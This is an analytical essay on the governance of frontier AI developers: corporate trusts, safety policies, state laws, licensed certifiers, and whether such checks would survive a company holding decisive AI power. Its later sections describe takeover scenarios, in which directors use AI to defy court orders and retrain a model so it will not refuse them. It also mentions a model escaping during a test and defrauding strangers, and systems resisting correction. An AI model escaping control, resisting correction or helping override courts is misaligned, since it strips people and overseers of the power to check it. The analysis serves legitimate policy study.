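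OpenAI can reasonably argue that it has done more to limit its own power than its competitors have. It has a committee with veto power, and a public official can ask whether the company has kept its promises.

Critics point out that many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to supervise. Aprill worries that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." A person who has approved a launch plan as a director of the company is unlikely to veto it as a director of the foundation. OpenAI has reduced the overlap a little. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

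The foundation's stake in the company creates a second difficulty, because the foundation would lose wealth if the committee halted an important model. Anthropic's trustees don't have this conflict, since neither they nor their trust has any financial stake in Anthropic. The foundation's stake does, however, give it an income that the company can't simply cut off, which the Oversight Board never had.

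Ordinarily, an internal group at OpenAI assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe to release. The committee intervenes only if it notices a problem and chooses to act. Aprill adds that it is hard to know how well any such company is governed, because the law requires it to publish so little.

### Safety policies and the people who check them

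The leading developers also publish policies on when a model becomes too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company writes reports on the risks its models pose. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the reports are good enough and what to do about them.

Sharma describes one exception. If Anthropic wants to go ahead mainly because other companies' systems already create much of the same risk, both the board and the trust must approve the report. This is the trustees' most direct power over a decision about a model. It is a sensible requirement, since a company in a race will be tempted to argue that its own model adds little to the risk.

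But a company can rewrite its own policy. The first version of Anthropic's, in 2023, committed it to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. According to *Time*, Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026 because it doubted that stopping alone would help while competitors carried on. That reasoning may be right, but anyone who had trusted the company because of the promise had no way to enforce it. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

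A California statute, SB 53, has given developers' own safety rules some legal force. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But each company still writes its own framework, and $1 million is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model.

Outside reviewers can tell the public whether a company's risk assessment is sound. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. AI companies have given METR free access and computing credits, but it says it doesn't take payment from them for evaluations, so it is more independent than a forest auditor whose client can hire someone more lenient. However, it depends on Anthropic for evidence and can't make the company change anything.

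### Asking the public

None of these arrangements gives a seat to users, or to people who don't use AI but are affected by it. Developers have instead tried asking the public what rules their models should follow.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes an experiment that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for an AI model and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the most widely supported rules into a constitution, then trained one small model on it and another on Anthropic's own constitution. The two constitutions overlapped by about half. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than the other and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

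Anthropic later added a principle from this work, on respecting disabled people, to the rules for Claude, but it didn't adopt the public's constitution. OpenAI did something similar in 2025, asking more than 1,000 people in several countries about the behaviour it wanted from its models. It accepted some of the changes their answers suggested and rejected others. In both cases the company chose the questions and kept the final decision. By contrast, when members of the Forest Stewardship Council pass a motion, the board has to carry it out.

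### What other developers have

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published safety frameworks, but they have given outsiders less power over their decisions. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for more independence, but the talks ended in 2021 without it. Google's two founders hold just over half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, whose Oversight Board rules on posts but not on AI model releases.

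xAI, Musk's AI company, shows how easily a company can give up the legal form on which the other devices rest. It began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC reported the following year, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission.

### How these devices compare with earlier ones

The developers' devices differ from the older ones mainly in who can change them and who can enforce them:

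| Device | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can amend | What outsiders can see | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN's US contract, until 2016 | ICANN's own bodies chose its directors | Domain companies, through fees | The US government and ICANN | The contract | The US government, by refusing to renew |
| Oversight Board's trust | Meta appoints the trustees, who appoint board members | Meta | The trustees, with Meta's consent | The agreement, and rulings with reasons | Mainly public opinion, if Meta defies a ruling |
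| Anthropic's trust | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Trustees hold no Anthropic equity | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | The agreement and the names of trustees | Trustees, Anthropic, the founders' company, or holders of 10% of other votes |
| OpenAI's foundation | Its own directors | It owns a large stake in OpenAI | For the memorandum, OpenAI and California | The memorandum | California's attorney general |
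| Anthropic's safety policy | Managers decide, and the board and trust approve some reports | Anthropic, though METR takes no fee | Anthropic | The policy and published risk reports | The board, and the attorney general under SB 53 |

Anthropic's trust and the Oversight Board's trust are both Delaware legal entities that a technology company created to hold power at a distance from itself. Anthropic's is more independent in the areas where a lack of independence most damaged the Oversight Board. Meta appoints the board's trustees and controls its budget, whereas Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors and get their power from a share, which, unlike a budget, doesn't run out.

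The Oversight Board has the advantage of giving orders. In an amendment to the trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2023), Meta committed that its platforms "intend to follow" the Board's decisions on individual posts. The wording is cautious, but each ruling is public and has a deadline, so outsiders can see whether Meta obeyed and count how often the Board disagreed with it. They have almost nothing to count at Anthropic. A trustee who was unhappy about a model might raise it privately with a director, and the public would never know whether it made any difference.

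OpenAI's memorandum, like ICANN's old contract, is an agreement with a government, so OpenAI can't excuse itself from it the way a company can from a promise made only to itself. The US government had a simpler remedy than California does, because it could give ICANN's work to another organization. California can't transfer ChatGPT to another company, so its attorney general would have to persuade a judge that OpenAI had broken the agreement, probably while the model in question was already in use.

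California's role is also partly an accident. The state has authority over OpenAI because OpenAI began as a charity, much as it had authority over ICANN during the sale of .org. Anthropic has always been a commercial company, so it has no such agreement, even though its models pose much the same risks. Californians elect the attorney general, so a ChatGPT user in Nairobi could object to the state's power over OpenAI, just as other governments resented the US government's special say over ICANN.

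## Why might these strategies fail for a private holder of decisive AI power?

California's attorney general can hold OpenAI to its memorandum only because OpenAI obeys court orders. ICANN and the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) also obey court orders, even though few people can avoid dealing with either body.

A company would have decisive AI power if it controlled AI capable enough to override the states, courts and rivals that might otherwise check the company. No company has that power today, and people disagree about whether any will. For a company to gain it, AI would have to outdo whole institutions at tasks such as hacking, persuasion and planning. The company would also have to develop such AI well before its rivals and keep its lead, without a government taking over the AI in the meantime.

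Forecasts of AI progress only partly help in judging whether one company will gain decisive AI power. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, and notes that leaders of the major laboratories now expect superintelligence within years. Someone could believe the laboratory leaders and still doubt that a single company will control superintelligence.

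If one did, there are four arguments that the legitimation strategies of earlier bodies would fail it.

### No exit and no enforcer

One argument starts from how earlier bodies behaved:

1. Private rule-makers have kept their commitments because people could leave them, or because an outside enforcer could make them comply.
2. A company with decisive AI power would face neither.
3. So nothing that disciplined earlier bodies would discipline this company.

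There is good evidence that exit can work. *Federal Rules of Platform Procedure* (Van Loo 2020) notes that under the right competitive pressure, some large companies settle disputes quickly, let people have their say and often give them more than the law would. People who depend on a company tend to fare worse. Amazon can ruin a small merchant by removing its listings, and one merchant complained that "Amazon is the judge, the jury, and the executioner."

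ICANN and the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) are a harder test because people can't easily leave them. Both changed course under pressure from an outside enforcer, ICANN over the sale of .org and CAS over its ties to the International Olympic Committee. These cases support the claim that a body people can't leave needs an enforcer. They also show that enforcers achieve only part of what critics want, since sports organisations still dominate appointments to CAS.

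The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) made concessions because it needed courts to recognise its rulings. A company whose AI could secure its own money, computers and buildings might not need anything that a court could refuse to give it.

Letting people opt out would not make the company's power legitimate either, because people who never used its AI would still live under that power. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that consent counts morally only when people have a reasonable alternative. His view in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) is that opting out of the digital world is already too burdensome to be a reasonable alternative.

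Meta's Oversight Board doesn't fit this argument well, because Meta has generally carried out the board's rulings on individual posts despite having little reason to fear that a court would enforce them. Concern for its reputation, or a wish to keep its word, can evidently help lead a company to comply.

But these rulings were only a small burden on Meta, and a bad reputation hurts a company mainly because users, staff and legislators can act on it. A company with decisive AI power could be hated without much harm to itself. It might still behave well if its leaders were decent, but outsiders would have trouble confirming that they were, and the next leaders might be different.

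### Who gave the company its power?

Suppose the leaders are decent. They publish their rules, give reasons for their decisions and let people appeal to an impartial panel. A second argument is that they would still have no right to rule:

1. People who govern others need to show why they, and not someone else, should hold the power.
2. Fair procedure shows only that they use the power properly.
3. The strategies of private bodies mostly improve procedure.
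4. So those strategies can't give a company the right to govern.

Companies already run something like a justice system. Van Loo (2016), in *The Corporation as Courthouse*, points out that customer service departments such as Apple's handle hundreds of millions of disputes a year. Companies can make these processes fairer, but Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws on Van Loo's argument that their authority still doesn't come from the consent of the people they govern, which is the authorisation gap.

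*From a Network to a Dilemma* (Abiri and Guidi, 2023) makes a similar criticism of social media companies that copy courts and bureaucracies. People accept law partly because they see their own political community as its author. A platform's rulebook has no such author, so even a perfect appeals system can't justify Mark Zuckerberg having so much power over public debate. Platforms that present themselves as ordinary businesses or media outlets do no better, because they are "too concerned with profit to be believed to act in the public interest". Abiri applies the same reasoning to AI developers that write constitutions for their models.

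These are mainly claims about what people will accept, and some of the evidence is against them. Abiri cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that people in China saw rules in proper legal form as more legitimate even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. This was true even of online censorship, although signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. The Facebook users in Pan and colleagues' experiment also seldom asked who had chosen the experts. A company might therefore persuade people to overlook the authorisation gap without closing it.

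Lazar's version of the objection is about the right to rule, so opinion polls can't refute it. In his lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) separates what power is for, how its holders use it, and who holds it. He considers the Oversight Board's decisions often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but says the board lacks authority to govern because Facebook created it unilaterally. In his view, authority must come from the governed community through democratic procedures, since otherwise some people stand above the rest, however kindly they behave.

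The problem extends to the AI itself. Claude's first constitution combined principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with others from Apple's terms of service, and did not rank them. Lazar concludes that the model decided much of what its rules meant, and so governed its users along with the company, although nobody had authorised it to do so either.

### What the company would owe the public

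Lazar also argues that people who govern through AI owe the public explanations. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether those governing are using their power properly and whether they have a right to it. He imagines a town that secretly appoints 100 litter constables and keeps no record of their names. When one of them orders you to pick up a wrapper, you can't tell the constable from any other stranger giving orders. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give its constables authority.

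On this account, a company that governed through AI would have to be able to explain:

- which rules its system applied, and on what evidence
- whether the system treated similar cases alike
- whether a trivial change in the facts would have changed the result
- which people were responsible, and who had authorised them

The company would not have to explain every calculation inside its model. Nor would the need for secrecy excuse it from explaining, because it could give sensitive explanations to elected representatives in private, as armed forces do. Lazar uses Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, an automated system that sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits, to show what explanations can reveal. A class action revealed that the system had estimated people's incomes with an averaging rule it should not have used.

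A company with decisive AI power could explain its rules and evidence very well. But it would have no good answer when asked who had authorised it, because its authority would come from its founders and investors.

This argument may rule out too much. Nobody elected the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) or ICANN, and a standard that condemns every private rule-maker does little to tell good ones from bad. Buchanan and Keohane deliberately avoided requiring democratic authorisation for global institutions, because there was no global democracy to provide it. Lazar can reply that the standard is looser when less is at stake, so it would not condemn the FSC, whose timber label firms are free to drop. That is reasonable, but it means that how serious the authorisation gap is depends on how much power is involved.

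Lazar also allows an exception for emergencies, when unaccountable power may be the only way to meet a grave and urgent threat. A company might invoke this exception if it believed a reckless rival was about to build the same AI, and it could be right. But if the company alone decides when the emergency starts and ends, it has given itself the power it was supposed to justify.

### A higher standard for greater power

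Third, if people demand more justification from a rule-maker when its decisions affect more people, do more harm and are harder to escape, they may demand the most from a company that could override governments. Procedures that are good enough for certifying timber would then fall well short.

Buchanan and Keohane wrote their legitimacy criteria for institutions that don't try to monopolise force and that need the consent of states for their major actions. Neither limit would apply to a company with decisive AI power. The criteria can still serve as a minimum for such a company, but meeting them might not be enough to justify its power.

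These strategies presume that democracies must keep consenting, and that presumption would be the first to fail. No democracy could refuse a company with decisive AI power, so a democracy's consent would mean little.

Minimal moral acceptability is easier to achieve. Buchanan and Keohane require little more than that an institution not violate basic human rights, and a well-run company could meet that standard. Others would require more. Rost draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that you are unfree if someone can interfere in your life at will, even if they never do. On that view, the company's good behaviour would not be enough, because people would still depend on its choosing to behave well.

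The comparative benefit criterion compares an institution with feasible alternatives, so it works only when the institution doesn't control which alternatives are feasible. The company could control this by stopping anyone else from building similar AI. It might still do very well on the criterion, especially if its AI cured diseases or made everyone richer, but it would pass partly because it had eliminated the competition.

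Institutional integrity has a similar weakness. It requires an institution to follow its own procedures and pursue its stated goals, and a company can meet that requirement by rewriting the procedures and goals. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause by changing its policy, so it did not break the policy.

The remaining requirements, to disclose information and allow challenges, work partly because insiders can't predict what outside critics will discover. AI that could watch all the critics at once might remove that uncertainty. The company could still publish honest reports and host debates about who should judge it, but nobody could make it act on the outcome.

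So it could meet some of the criteria, but only for as long as it wanted to.

High stakes can also count in the company's favour. Buchanan and Keohane accept that an institution may fall short of their standards and still deserve support if the alternatives are bad enough. If the only alternative were a dictator with the same AI, many people would sensibly prefer the company. Keohane later adapted the standards for places that lack both strong government and real democratic publics, so he doesn't treat them as fixed.

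This is a good reason to support the company for a while. But Buchanan and Keohane require the institution to have the means and the will to correct its failing. The company's failing is that nobody can check it, so to meet this condition it would have to be giving up its power. It would also be odd to excuse the company because governments were weak if it had weakened them.

### A vote to remove the board

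The last argument is about promises:

1. A commitment binds a company only while someone else can enforce it.
2. Trusts, charters and agreements with officials all rely on courts, and on people who do what courts say.
3. A company with decisive AI power could defeat a court order.
4. So its commitments would stop binding it once it had that power, even if the documents stayed the same.

A hypothetical company's charter lets a community of ten million people remove its board by a two-thirds vote. The community is unhappy with how the company uses its AI, and 80% vote to remove the board.

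In an ordinary company, the old directors would soon be powerless. A judge would confirm the result, the bank would stop accepting their signatures, and staff would take instructions from the new board. If the old directors refused to leave, the police would remove them. None of this would take much courage, because each person would expect the others to follow the court.

Now suppose that the old board controls AI that can defeat any court order. The board can use it to move the company's money before the bank freezes it, keep the data centres running if the engineers resign, and shut the police out of its buildings and networks. The community's vote would then remove the directors only if they chose to leave.

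The board may be less likely to defy a vote openly than to make an excuse for ignoring it. The directors could announce, and might even believe, that a foreign government had manipulated the voters. They could then promise a new vote in a year and cite an analysis by their own AI that nobody else could check.

People can usually test such a claim in several ways, so a court or a newspaper may catch what the auditors miss. Rost argues that these checks stop being independent when the gap in ability becomes extreme, because they all rely on people being able to understand what they oversee. Rost was analysing a superintelligent AI that governs people, but a company's overseers would be at much the same disadvantage if only the company could use such an AI.

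The vote would still establish that the directors had lost their right to rule under the company's own charter, and some staff might refuse to work for them. OpenAI's employees reversed a board decision in 2023 by threatening to leave. Such a threat weakens as AI does more of the employees' work.

One response to this argument is that developers could train the AI to refuse to help directors defy a court. Directors who tried would then lose the AI's help, the source of their power. If the training worked, the company's commitment could hold even when no outsider was strong enough to enforce it.

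There is a serious possibility that the model itself would refuse to help directors who ignored a vote, but nobody knows whether it would do so reliably. Lazar notes that developers can't formally guarantee how complex models will behave. Rost considers it an open question whether a system capable of resisting correction can be made to accept it. Someone would also have to tell the model who had won a disputed vote, and directors who could retrain the model could train it not to refuse.

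Existing arrangements give a little evidence on whether oversight gets harder as AI improves. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six of them, from American courts' use of sentencing software to AI developers' voluntary commitments, on six dimensions. Legitimacy and people's ability to contest decisions were strained more consistently than the ability to correct or stop a system. Both were already strained for the sentencing software, which predicts reoffending no better than untrained volunteers do.

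This suggests that a company's right to govern can be in doubt long before its AI is superhuman, while the means of correcting it depend more on good design. But one person made these ratings. The most capable models in the sample also had some of the weakest institutions around them, so Rost can't tell whether capability or weak institutions caused the strain.

### Could AI power stay divided?

All four arguments depend on one company getting far ahead. Several companies now build very capable AI and compete fiercely. If that continues, a court could use one company's AI to enforce an order against another, or to check whether a vote had really been corrupt. The court's AI might not have to be as good as the AI of the company it is ruling against. Rost cites research in which weaker supervisors could partly oversee stronger models.

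Competition between AI companies is the best reason to doubt that the worst case will happen. It gives less reason to think the public would be well placed if the worst case is avoided. Rivals restrain one another when it suits them, and three companies with similar AI could agree on rules that suited all three. Evelyn Douek makes this complaint about content cartels. Competition would also have to last, because a single lapse might let one company pull ahead for good.

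### The Pentagon and Anthropic

States can still put heavy pressure on AI developers, as a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

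On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The company applied for a rehearing of the appeals court case on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

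Anthropic responded to the designation by hiring lawyers, as any other company would. It clearly doesn't have decisive AI power, and a government that can punish a leading developer could presumably act against a company that was trying to gain that power.

But the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for trying to limit what the military could do with the company's AI, not enforcing a commitment that Anthropic had made to the public. An outside enforcer can push a company towards less restraint as well as more, just as a government can withhold its dues from the World Anti-Doping Agency to get weaker drug testing. If a state forced a company to hand over AI that could override every other check, the state would hold the decisive power. Its citizens might be able to vote the government out, but people in other countries could not.

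The case is also weak evidence about a much stronger company. The Pentagon could hurt Anthropic because Anthropic wanted government business and would obey a judge. A company with decisive AI power might not want government business, and it might not obey a judge.

### Promises made early

Companies could make commitments now, while courts can still enforce them, and these might last after courts no longer can, since many people keep promises without being forced to. Directors and staff who have followed a rule for twenty years may never seriously consider breaking it, and new employees may join because of it.

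The record of earlier bodies is mixed. After US oversight ended, ICANN held one more accountability review, which supports the hopeful view, but then put off the next one indefinitely. Meta can't take back the money it put into the Oversight Board's trust, but it now pays less. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than three years.

Commitments held up best when a company had given something away for good, and worst when it had to keep choosing to honour them. A company with decisive AI power could take back whatever it had given away, so this distinction would disappear. Its early promises would then depend on habit and conviction, which may be strong in the people who made the promises but are harder to pass on to their successors.

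Some early commitments could avoid this problem by helping to stop the company from gaining decisive power at all. For example, while a court can still enforce the agreement, the company could agree to give an independent body access to its most capable models and enough computing power to run them. If the company later tried to ignore a vote against its board, the court could call on that body's AI.

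## Which strategies could be carried over to AI, and on what conditions?

Several companies still compete to build the most capable AI, and courts can give them orders. Strategies that would fail against a company with decisive AI power might therefore work today. Scholars, legislators and the companies have proposed new bodies for AI, often modelled on older ones. Each older body depended on particular conditions, only some of which hold for AI.

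### An ICANN for AI

The review *International AI Institutions* lists 49 proposals for a global AI body, sorted into seven models. *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* suggests that charitable funders pay for a prototype immediately, much as the founders of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) went ahead without a forest treaty.

Charles Mok's CircleID article *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* explains why ICANN's multistakeholder model suited the internet. Some of the internet's critical resources are limited and have to be run in a unique way. The US government wanted to hand over their administration, and the internet's pioneers were available to design the new arrangement.

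AI doesn't meet the first two conditions. Pisanty (2026) replied to Mok in *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* that AI has no central point of control like the domain name system, at least not yet. A developer that disliked an AI body's rules could ignore them, and its models would still run. Governments also seem more interested in gaining power over AI than in giving it up. Stan reports that 21 countries and the EU called in September 2026 for international oversight of the most advanced AI.

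A designer could try to create the missing control point by licensing the connections to AI models. Many businesses reach these models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a developer's model. A body that licensed APIs could cut off a developer that broke its rules. But developers run the APIs themselves, so a law would have to force them to obey the body's decisions. Licensing also would not cover openly published models, which anyone can run without a developer's API.

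In *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, Bekele adds that ICANN succeeded partly by keeping to a narrow technical job, whereas AI affects work, elections and war. She also considers ICANN's accountability too weak to copy. Her own dispute with ICANN gives her a reason to think so, but her point about scope does not depend on that dispute.

Pisanty still thinks a multistakeholder approach could suit some AI problems if people define them narrowly. One might be keeping a shared register of AI agents, so that a website could tell whose agent was visiting. Everyone would gain from using the same list, as they do with domain names.

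### Private regulators with a government licence

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that governments license private bodies to certify AI developers. He doubts that a traditional regulator could adapt fast enough, and he doesn't want judges and juries with no expertise in AI to write the first rules. His design works like this:

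1. A legislature creates a commission made up of officials from expert agencies and members whom politicians appoint.
2. The commission licenses private bodies that have technical skill and are independent of the industry. It should license several, so that they compete.
3. A developer that wants to join chooses one of these bodies, which certifies it against published standards and audits it every year.
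4. In return, the developer gets a safe harbour, which means that people can't sue it for harm that others cause by misusing its models.
5. The developer loses this protection if the private body withdraws its certificate. It also can't rely on the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
6. The commission regularly audits the private bodies. It can revoke the licence of one that behaves negligently, for example by ignoring a developer's breaches.

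People could still sue over harm the developer caused itself, such as a model escaping during a test and defrauding strangers.

Ball compares AI developers to telephone companies, which don't have to compensate the victims of a fraudster who used the phone. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, which a telephone company can't do with its lines. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards a developer might provide.

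The safe harbour also takes a right away from people who never agreed to the bargain. If someone used a certified model to start an epidemic, the victims' families might get nothing from its developer. To soften this, Ball suggests limiting full protection to smaller harms, such as those involving less than $500 million of property damage. For larger harms, the protection could disappear, or courts could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise.

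Under the proposal, an elected legislature would give the private bodies their authority to make rules, but voters in other countries would have no say in it.

Ball's design resembles FINRA and the nuclear industry's INPO, which both depended on a federal agency that could step in. The design also needs developers to want what the licence offers.

### What American lawmakers have passed

No state has adopted the whole design. California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, includes the licensing but not the reward. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* names the bill's sponsor as Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal.

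According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to hire one, and those that do get no safe harbour, although an audit can count as evidence if someone sues them. Developers therefore have little to gain from hiring one unless their customers start asking for audits.

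Illinois instead makes audits compulsory. A law signed on 6 July makes it the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). MeriTalk SLG (2026) puts the threshold at $500 million and reports that the bill passed 110 to 0 in the state House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the audit requirement takes effect later. Auditors will check compliance with the law, but each developer still writes its own plan for reducing catastrophic risks.

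One version of Virginia's bill would have created licences for verification organisations (LegiList, *SB 384*, 2026), but the law the governor signed in April only orders a commission to study the idea (Tech Jacks Solutions, *Virginia Becomes First State to Legislate Toward Independent AI Safety Verification*, 2026). In Congress, two legislators from different parties have released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act", which would have the federal government license the organisations and require large developers to use them (DLA Piper, 2026).

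Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body in July 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes the plan. Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for deploying a model in the United States.

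The White House considered a similar body. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. The three companies have not decided whether their planned Standards Authority would test models itself. They don't expect its first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models.

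### Shopping for a lenient certifier

If developers can choose their certifier, they may choose the least demanding one, which gives certifiers a reason to relax their standards to win business. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this with credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose debt they rated and lost much of the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

Ball's main safeguard is a collective penalty. If the commission revokes a certifier's licence, every developer with that certifier loses its safe harbour, including those that did nothing wrong. A careful developer therefore has reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax.

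Whether this works depends on how likely revocation is. Suppose a lenient certifier would save a developer $50 million a year, and losing the safe harbour would cost it $2 billion. If there is a 1% chance each year that the commission revokes the licence, the expected annual loss is $20 million, so the developer does better with the lenient certifier. At 5%, the expected loss rises to $100 million, and the developer does better with a strict one.

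A commission may be less likely to revoke a lax certifier's licence the more developers rely on it. If most of the industry used one such certifier, revoking its licence would expose all those developers to lawsuits at once. The commission might not dare to do that, and developers would know it. Ball accepts that the penalty is blunt and intends it only for serious misconduct.

He also suggests making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards, and limiting how many staff come from the industry. These rules would reduce favouritism, but a certifier would still need clients. Similarly, California's law forbids an auditor to accept a fee that depends on the result, but a developer that dislikes the result can still hire a different auditor the next year.

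The Gujarat pollution experiment suggests that a better safeguard is to assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund. This would reduce the competition Ball wants, though a commission could preserve some of it by letting developers choose among approved standards but not choose their auditors. The Council on Foreign Relations' article also proposes separating the funding, so that AI companies would pay for shared testing tools but not for the work of defining "safe".

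### Buyers and insurers

Certification can spread without any law if large customers insist on it. Linford & Co's *AI Regulatory Compliance in 2026* (2026) gives the example of SOC 2 reports, in which an independent auditor assesses how well a technology supplier protects its customers' data. Large buyers began to demand these reports, and within a few years suppliers could hardly sell to big companies without one. Linford & Co is an audit firm, so it would profit if the same happened with AI.

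Home Depot gave the FSC similar force by favouring certified wood. In both cases buyers had other suppliers and stood to lose either their own data or their reputation with campaigners.

Business customers can choose among several AI developers today, so they could probably enforce standards on matters that affect them, such as leaks of confidential files. They have much less reason to care whether a stranger could use the same model to make a weapon. A bank that switched to a safer developer would pay the full cost of switching, while most of the benefit would go to other people. Campaigners might change that by shaming the bank, as they did with Home Depot over logging, but it is harder to show the public a dangerous ability inside a model than a cleared forest.

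Insurers have a more direct interest, because they pay when things go wrong. INPO's ratings already affect nuclear plants' premiums. But insurers need to estimate the risk. Ball recounts that in the 1980s, when American liability law had become very unpredictable, vaccine makers, aircraft makers and even day-care providers struggled to find or afford insurance. Nobody has a claims history for an AI catastrophe, so insurers might refuse to cover one.

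Insurance also conflicts with the safe harbour. A developer that nobody can sue over misuse doesn't need to insure against those lawsuits, so an insurer can't use the premium to make it more careful. Legislators who want insurers to discipline AI companies would have to leave the companies liable for at least the larger harms.

### An appeal board for several AI companies

Meta's Oversight Board would like to do for AI companies what it does for Facebook. In *What We're Working on Next*, its co-chair Carozza (2026) said the board would focus particularly on AI that year, but by May Meta had still not agreed to the changes that would let the board work with other companies.

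The Oversight Board has used publicity instead. In July 2026 it published a study of leading AI models. The models were twice as likely to refuse to criticise repressive governments as other governments, according to *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 October the board addressed an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026).

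A shared board could avoid one of the Oversight Board's worst problems, its reliance on one company for funding. If six companies paid into a fund under long contracts, none of them could cut off the board's funding alone. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* argues that such a board should also apply external norms that people around the world already accept, and publish its decisions so that outsiders can criticise them.

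The Oversight Board's rulings work because each one concerns a particular post that Meta can restore or remove. AI companies make some decisions of that kind, such as closing a user's account. A model's answers are different because a chatbot that refuses to help a journalist criticise a government may agree when she asks again, and nobody else sees either answer. A board could treat her complaint as evidence of a wider pattern, but it would then be judging how the company trains its model. On policy questions like that, Meta has to consider the Oversight Board's advice but doesn't have to follow it.

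### Releasing a risky model

Imagine a developer with a new model that might help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The developer's own tests are inconclusive, and a rival plans to release a similar model in six weeks. Today the decision would rest with the company's leaders and whatever committee or trust they had agreed to. The proposed designs would change that to very different degrees:

| Design | Who could stop the release | What they would know | If the developer refused to stop |
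|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN-style body | Its members, if developers had signed contracts giving them that power | Whatever the contracts made the developer submit | The body could end the contract, which would matter only if the developer needed something from it |
| Ball's licensed certifier | Nobody directly, but the certifier could threaten to withdraw its certificate | Its yearly audit and any tests its standards required | The developer could release the model but would lose its safe harbour |
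| Hassabis's body, once compulsory | The body, with US law behind it | Its own tests, over up to thirty days | The developer would break the law by deploying the model in the United States |
| Certification backed by buyers or insurers | Nobody directly, but customers could stop buying and insurers could withdraw cover | Mostly the certificate, not the tests behind it | The developer would lose some sales or pay for its own losses |
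| Shared appeal board | Nobody, because no user would have a decision to appeal yet | Complaints that arrived after the release | The board could only criticise the company |

Under Ball's design, the developer might release the model without defying anyone. A yearly audit could easily come after the six weeks, so a certifier would need a rule requiring tests before each risky release. The exception for recklessness could still make the developer hesitate, because a jury might later treat the inconclusive tests as a warning that the company ignored. But liability would help only if the company could pay for the damage, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

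Only Hassabis's body has both the time and the power to stop the release. Thirty days would fit within the six weeks, and the rival would face the same test, so the developer would lose less by waiting. But the body would struggle to decide what to do if its own tests were inconclusive too. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' article, there is no settled science for assessing these models. The law would therefore have to specify whether the developer must show that a model is safe or the body must show that it is dangerous. The body would also have no power over a model the developer used only internally, unless the law covered such use.

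### If one developer dominates

Buyer pressure, competing certifiers and a shared appeal board all suit an industry with many developers, but they would lose most of their force if one company pulled far ahead. Customers couldn't threaten to go elsewhere, certifiers would depend on a single client, and the appeal board would again depend on a single funder. Even the threat of losing a safe harbour would deter the company less if it could afford to pay almost any claim.

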